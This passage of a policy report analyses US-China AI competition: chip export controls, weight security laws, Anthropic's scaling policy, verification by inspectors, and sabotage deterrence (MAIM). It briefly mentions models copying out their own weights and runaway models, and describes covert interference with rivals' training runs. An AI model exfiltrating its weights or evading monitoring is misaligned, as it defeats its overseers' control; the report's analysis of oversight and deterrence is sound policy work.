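American policy on legal sales has swung back and forth, most visibly over the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses such exports, began judging applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied as they passed through the country.

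By 11 May, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), the bureau had licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the number applicants had requested. Beijing then blocked many of these chips itself because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It admitted small numbers and left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason.

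Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and some buy smuggled chips. Amodei argued that smuggling is limited because people can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. 80,000 Hours describes one network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, though discovered cases show only the minimum amount of smuggling. Enforcement seems to help. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

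A location check would make smuggled chips easier to find. Senator Tom Cotton's 2025 bill, the Chip Security Act, would require one. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it with a signature that only that chip can produce, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from somewhere else. The check also locates only the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if everyone using it were in Beijing.

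That matters because renting has been the largest channel. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this channel. Under the rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence before it can use advanced American chips to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,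 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take nearly eight months to train the 100-billion-weight model in the first section's example, and more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many separate data centres. This would help it run models but not train a large one, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a unit.

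The rule may not survive in court. The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it the missing authority. The bill passed the House but has not become law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau can impose every part of the rule without it. The bureau now claims that supplying China with computing power over the internet has been illegal since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks.

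Congress may go further. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that by 23 November a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. The House version had nothing comparable. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, cleared a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January.

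### The abandoned control on model weights

The United States also briefly had a rule on exporting the models themselves. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models. A companion provision extended the control to weights that companies produced abroad with American chips.

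Industry and allied governments protested, mostly about the rule's chip provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on weights and its companion provision are gone.

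The control would have done little against theft, because thieves would not have applied for export licences. It would have let the government limit where developers could lawfully put their own weights, for example by refusing to let a company run its best model in a badly protected foreign data centre. If the lead is worth protecting, it is odd that American export law now restricts a few hundred rented chips but has no control written for the far more valuable weights that such chips produce or run.

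### Measures against distillation

Distillation saves a rival computing power, so American officials treat it as a way around the chip controls. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Penalties have so far lagged behind such accusations.

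Some people want the US government to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had listed none of them for distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on the subject.

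Two bills are before Congress. H.R. 8283, which Hansen calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was still a proposal on 15 November. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced on 22 October, went to a House committee. It would impose no penalties, but would have NIST, the government's standards institute, agree with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on preventing them.

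On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint report concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The report recommends penalizing those who extract them and, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes, banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These recommendations are not law. A ban on government use would take some customers from the copiers, but it would not stop the copying.

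### Do the controls speed up China's own chips?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that keeping American chips out of China gives the market to Chinese competitors, who will use the income to catch up. If he is right, export controls give the United States a few years of advantage, after which it permanently loses its leverage. Some evidence supports him. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judged that it was already too late for Nvidia by August 2026, because domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market.

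But the H200 episode counts against him. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing kept most of them out. China evidently wants to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones, so renewed sales would probably not end the effort, even if the early controls made it more urgent. Taking over a protected home market would still leave China far short of American production, given its shortage of machines and memory. 80,000 Hours points out that Huang also has an obvious commercial interest in selling the chips. The same article notes that Sacks, who thought every month counted, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

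The controls slow China but also, less obviously, speed up the leader. American cloud companies cannot get enough chips, so someone else, usually an American customer, buys each chip that China does not get. The controls therefore widen the gap without delaying the most dangerous systems, and this helps with safety only if the leader uses the extra months for safety work.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

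A deeper objection is that the premises of the race lead to the opposite conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) address proposals for a crash American programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a race makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and if governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They accept both assumptions and examine what else follows from them.

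The rival therefore has a strong reason to stop the leader from finishing. If espionage works, the rival steals the research and keeps up, so the leader gains little. If security is good enough to stop the spies, the rival may attack data centres or chip factories while it still can. Security that prevents theft therefore makes an attack more likely, a trade-off that advocates of strict security seldom mention.

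Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and that 2026 paper warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the leader in a race to superintelligence might avoid attack by a rival. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. The leader might keep its progress secret, but this is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres. The rival might also hold back because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is too close for the leader to spare any time for safety. A long lead therefore leaves the most time for safety but is also the most likely to provoke an attack.

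They describe two more dangers for a country that wins the race. Only very rapid progress would give it a decisive advantage, since others could match slow progress, but rapid progress leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Whoever controlled the system would also have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

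They conclude from this that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to winning but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even fairly weak trust would be enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

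The result depends on the payoff for winning alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 12, racing is worth 1 + 11q, which is more than the 10q from not racing, however much the two sides trust each other. Supporters of a race who expect to control what they build and to be safer with it would choose a number like 12. Katzke and Futerman's case for a low number is strong if superintelligence is as sudden and powerful as they assume. It is weaker if progress is gradual, but then a lead of a few months also matters less.

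Supporters of export controls also reply that the paper argues only against a crash programme, not against every kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Chip controls could serve that more modest aim and might even make restraint easier. If Chinese developers depend on American chips and models to keep up, as 80,000 Hours argues, cutting off access to both would let American developers slow down without being overtaken.

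Beijing does not accept the modest description. It rejected the American claims about distillation in September and threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that after the November rule, China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security, and development interests". A government that sees the controls as an attack on its development has little reason to believe that the leader will use its extra time for everyone's safety, particularly when nothing obliges the leader to.

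## The case for binding every developer to the same limits

Supporters of a rule binding every developer argue that at least one of many developers is likely to drop its limits. Securing model weights and staying ahead both delay that developer, but neither restricts what it may do once it catches up. A common rule would, and it would also bind the leader and spare careful developers the safety tax.

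A company can promise to hold back if others do, a legislature can require the companies in its jurisdiction to hold back, and governments can agree to bind one another. Rules that reach further are harder to get everyone to accept.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The most detailed conditional promise is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, because it did not expect rivals to do the same. An appendix to version 3.4, in effect since July, describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

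- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and will delay until it does.
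- **A competitor finds a better protection.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

If Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one reckless, neither promise to delay applies, because it has no lead and can't say that all its competitors have strong protections. The appendix therefore requires least of Anthropic when a less restricted developer is close behind or level, which is when the public most needs somebody to hold back. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases too, and adds in its log of changes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though it would have had that freedom without any policy.

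The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile, because one careless company is enough to cancel it. If each of five competitors independently has a 90% chance of having strong protections and being able to prove it, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

If every developer made the same conditional promise, they could all keep it by doing nothing, because each would be waiting for evidence that the others were careful and none would have to supply it. Such promises can maintain a high standard once everyone has reached it, but some developer has to reach it first, at some disadvantage to itself, and give the others convincing evidence that it has.

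Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, point out that the old promise was also conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its measures if competitors lacked similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic now needs a reason to raise its protections, rather than a reason to lower them as before. It recommends SL4 security, the level RAND designed to stop most routine operations by leading states, for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt it alone.

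Williams and Freund are fairly sympathetic, because they think an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that nobody expects the company to keep. They also observe that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it is.

### Why a shared regime would ease the security problem

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to prevent weight theft by the most capable plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Actors inside the regime need not treat each other as threats.

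The most capable states are the hardest attackers to stop, and RAND's experts could not agree whether any defence would seriously hinder them. If those states joined an agreement holding every developer to the same limits, it could reduce this threat where technical defences might not. Developers would then mainly have to guard against criminals, smaller states and their own disloyal staff.

This depends heavily on whether the agreement is credible. A government might sign and steal anyway, in case the others cheat. If the agreement also stopped new training, a stolen model would become more valuable, because the thief could not lawfully train a replacement. Developers could safely relax their security only if the regime would catch a member running weights that it should not have. That is the hardest violation to find, as the discussion of inspection below shows.

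### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover the security of frontier models. They differ mainly in whether a developer must meet a specific standard.

| Law | Whom it covers | Duty to secure weights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU; the code binds only those that sign it | Decide which attackers to stop, including insiders and outsiders other than states, and protect the model accordingly | The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
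| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a plan for securing unreleased weights, and follow it | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers, from January 2027 | Largely the same | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

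*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the two state laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. The laws therefore require developers to publish their limits and follow them, but do not set the same limits for every developer.

The state laws and the EU code cover models that a company has not released, which are often the ones most worth stealing. Anthropic's staff had an early version of its Mythos Preview model for six weeks before the company announced it. Employees may also use versions without the usual safety filters, so a thief who took one of those would not have to remove the filters. The state laws require a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on them every three months or on another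 reasonable schedule. The EU code requires signatories to protect against insiders and against models that copy out their own weights.

SB 53 and the EU code treat theft differently. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a spy without having to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The EU code treats the loss of weights as serious in itself. It also exempts a developer from the security duties if anyone can already download a more capable model, which is sensible because a thief would gain little.

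All three leave gaps where less restricted developers are likely to be. A company that refuses to sign the EU code, as Meta did in 2025, must still satisfy the AI Act but can propose its own way of doing so. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. None of these laws can in practice be enforced against a Chinese laboratory that sells nothing in Europe or America. Such a laboratory can still reach users there by publishing its weights, which requires no local office or bank account that a court could seize.

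The penalties are also small compared with what is at stake. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. The EU's 3% equals about 11 days of revenue, which a company would notice but might still pay to keep a valuable lead.

### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies instead signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI.

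Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control that the companies accepted, none of which concerns the theft of model weights. Each company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks this independently. A committee of independent directors reads the audits and makes the company fix the problems found.

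In one respect the accord is stricter than SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board reviews by 31 January.

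But nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry. A signatory that leaves loses some reputation, but companies that never signed don't face even that penalty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a step back from a June order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The administration has also asked a new task force to consider whether existing liability law could hold AI companies to account. If it could, a plaintiff could use the auditors' reports after an accident to show what the company knew.

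### Proposals to slow everyone down

The accord commits its signatories to monitoring their models but doesn't limit how fast they develop them. Two weeks before it, Amodei, who had earlier made the case for staying ahead of China, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to match that commitment. Neither company has agreed to slow down unless others do.

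The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to be fatal if anyone builds it soon, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until it could go ahead safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what the first section's example model would need. It would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

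At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could secretly break it with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Because methods improve, the draft also prohibits research that would make dangerous systems easier to build. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, then after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 1.8 × 10²⁶ do today. A treaty that limited only computing power would therefore become much weaker within a few years, but limiting research means policing ideas. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

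### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the two governments have been far more modest. In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one keeps the word "AI".

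Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) covers a speech in November by Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, who expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. That would be useful even without a treaty, because a developer can hardly match a rival's precautions without knowing what they are. The incident channel is less developed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The channel would work better for an accident with a runaway model than for a theft, because the victim of a theft might be alerting the thief.

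Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements from the meeting mention this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

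So far, nothing the two governments have announced limits what a developer may build, release or leave unguarded. The talks do give a reason to meet to officials who might one day negotiate such limits. Regular contact might also help a little with the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so. Being able to check whether the other side is holding back would help much more.

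### How inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification focus on hardware, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which come from very few factories. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations in six months would need about 16,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 22 megawatts.

Inspectors could start by counting chips, recording each one as it leaves the factory and tracking it to its buyer and data centre. But the count would have to be very accurate. If the world has ten million such chips and the inventory misses 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete the secret run in a month. A count that started today would also have to find the chips that people already have, including smuggled ones. It would not find a thief who runs stolen weights on a few machines, because so few could fall within its margin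 of error.

Satellites and electricity records can reveal large undeclared sites. A project that draws hundreds of megawatts needs power lines and cooling equipment that are difficult to hide, but a 22-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary data centre. A training run ten times over MIRI's limit would need only 1,600 chips and about 2 megawatts for six months, and could fit inside a factory. Strict limits are therefore harder to police than loose ones, which is a problem for people who think only a strict limit is safe.

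Inspectors inside a declared data centre have an easier task because they can check a random sample of chips. If the operator is secretly misusing 5% of its chips, a sample of 90 has a 99% chance of including at least one misused chip. The inspectors still have to work out what each chip has been doing. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. The developer would hand over a history of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to confirm that the declared data and program produce the recorded weights. Inspectors could detect a hidden run by finding a saved record that matches no declared run.

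Such records could also catch a thief who used a declared data centre. The thief never trained the stolen model, so there would be no genuine record of its training for inspectors to reproduce. The thief could avoid this check by running the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits in the memory of 16 H100s, the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Those chips could produce at most about 3,000 tokens a second, enough for a few dozen users at a time. Retraining the model on a billion tokens to change its behaviour would take the same chips about 11 days and use less than 1% of the draft's limit on training.

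Sixteen chips would not be enough, though, for a government that wanted to run a stolen model as thousands of automated researchers or train a successor from it. That would take a large cluster, which inspectors would have about as good a chance of finding as any other. Verification could therefore limit how much a thief gets out of a stolen model, but it could not prevent a small group from using one to launch a cyberattack or develop a weapon.

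Whistleblowers are the only check here that doesn't depend on the number of chips. If 500 people know about a hidden project and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is over 99%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large training project, which needs many specialists, than the use of stolen weights, which needs very few. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but in a country that imprisons informants, the same fear may keep nearly everyone quiet. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but an international agreement would have to offer whistleblowers somewhere safe to go.

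A 2025 study for RAND by Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods of detecting hidden AI projects that use thousands of chips. Some methods are built into chips or attached to them, and others rely on people. The study cautioned that engineers had not yet built or properly tested some of the technology. If each of six independent methods had only a 30% chance of detecting a large hidden project, together they would have an 88% chance. The combined chance would be lower if a government could defeat several of them at once.

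### Cheats and holdouts

The main objection to binding every developer is that the least careful are the least likely to comply. Some will sign an agreement and break it, and others will refuse to sign. Only the careful developers would then slow down, and those the rule was meant to restrain would take the lead.

Supporters of common limits reply to the worry about cheating that a frontier training run is large enough for inspectors to have a fair chance of finding it, which is enough if the penalty is severe. Suppose a government gains 10 from cheating successfully and loses 40 if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If the government loses only 1 when caught, inspectors have to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. Penalties therefore matter as much as technology, and the fines in the state laws would do little to deter a developer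 that expected to win a race.

Most countries can't make advanced chips and would find it very hard to start, so a coalition that included the main producers could refuse to supply any country that stayed out of an agreement. American export controls have shown that such a refusal can hurt, but also that some chips still get through. China is the exception, because it already makes chips and is determined to make more. An agreement would have to include both China, the rival that most people in this debate worry about, and the United States, which has the current leaders. Advocates reply that if these two governments agreed, the rest would be manageable, but these two also have the most to gain from cheating.

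Neither reply works well for weights that somebody has already stolen or published. No one can withhold chips from a group that needs only 16 of them, and inspectors are unlikely to find such a group. A treaty would have to rely on developers' own security to stop further thefts, and it would come too late for any dangerous model already in circulation. Governments therefore have reason to agree on limits before such models exist, though they have seldom acted that early without a disaster to prompt them.

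The objection is weakest for large training projects, the case where people raise it most often. An agreement covering them doesn't need to catch every cheat, because one who has to work slowly, in small clusters and with few staff, falls behind developers that work in the open. The objection is stronger when a powerful state openly breaks the agreement, using its own chips and data centres. Fines and trade sanctions might not be enough to stop it, and MIRI accepts in its draft that the coalition may have to use force. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain such a state even without an agreement.

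## The case for deterring rivals with the threat of sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to wreck it, with or without an agreement between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries in a moratorium on frontier AI should be willing to destroy an outsider's data centre by air strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start with the threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* and hope agreements will follow. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the standoff they expect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

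Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the same fear as Katzke and Futerman, who warned that a rival might attack the leader of a race before the leader could finish. A state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, perhaps including ways to neutralise nuclear arsenals, and its rivals could not rely on it to hold back or to keep the system under control. But Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude, more hopefully, that a leader who foresaw the attack would not try for a monopoly.

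### The steps of escalation

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to begin quietly and get worse only if the rival carries on:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got. They may also steal the weights.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly interfere with training, so that the model turns out worse than it should.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt the data centres or the services they depend on.
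4. Physical attacks destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the rival several chances to back down and let the attacker see whether anything harsher is necessary. The three write that they are not advocating attacks, but they want governments to preserve and organise the standoff, which they think will arise in any case.

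MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives its author's views and not the whole institute's, lists what such a threat needs in order to deter. There must be a line that the rival has to cross on the way to superintelligence, and both sides must know where it is. The threatening state must be able to detect when the rival crosses it, and be able and willing to strike. The damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must weigh one against the other.

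Deterrence also requires restraint from the state making the threat, because its rival has no reason to stop if it expects to be attacked anyway. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself.

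### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the two kinds of deterrence on seven points.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A missile launch, which nobody can mistake for anything else | Gradual progress, with no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in flight | Developers might hide their work, and outsiders may misjudge what a model can do |
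| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to hit back | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unknown |
| Effect of a strike | Near-certain devastation | Owners can rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere |
| Risk that the technology acts by itself | Very low | Plausible for advanced AI |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think this way yet |

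Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked. A state sabotages a project because the project threatens it, and the prospect of sabotage can deter the builder even if nobody identifies the saboteur. This answers the third and fourth rows. The first, second and fifth still count against their argument, since a state has to know when to strike and expect the strike to work.

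Hendrycks and Khoja think a closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China does. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes to keep order.

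### Recognising the moment to act

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line for sabotage at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved, which he calls an intelligence recursion. This is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to become overwhelming. But laboratories automate research gradually. If AI does 40% of a laboratory's research one month and 42% the next, a rival has no better reason to attack in the second month than in the first, and the same is true of a similarly small increase at 90%.

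Drawing the line earlier, at particular abilities, also has problems. MIRI observes in its essay that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to make these judgments from abroad.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could make the line clearer through talks or, if talks failed, through a small first act of sabotage. This is a fair answer, but everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas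 a laboratory's rivals, and even its own government, might not be sure that it had crossed a line on AI research.

Jason Ross Arnold develops the visibility problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold expects governments both to miss real breakthroughs and to attack harmless projects.

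False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one of a rival's twenty large projects is dangerous, and that analysts judge each project correctly 90% of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. The analysts will also have a 10% chance of missing the dangerous project.

Faster progress makes this worse. The critic David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections. Delaney notes that the threat of sabotage fits a middle range, where progress is slow enough for rivals to notice but too fast for them to match. Arnold adds that even a small chance of a sudden breakthrough gives a nervous government a reason to strike early.

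MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of enough computing power to train a frontier model. Hardware is easier to monitor than ideas, both here and in treaty inspections. But everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and states would have to threaten projects that are not yet dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary and would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The essay calls this circular, because without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat.

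### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a few hard-to-replace suppliers make the best chips. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because quietly spoiling one training run is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry.

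However, quiet interference may only delay a rival. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something looks wrong. MIRI's essay says that even the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Its author has also taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. In the games he describes, both sides slowed down but neither stopped. If sabotage slows both sides by a fifth, a twelve-month project takes fifteen months and the side that was ahead stays ahead.

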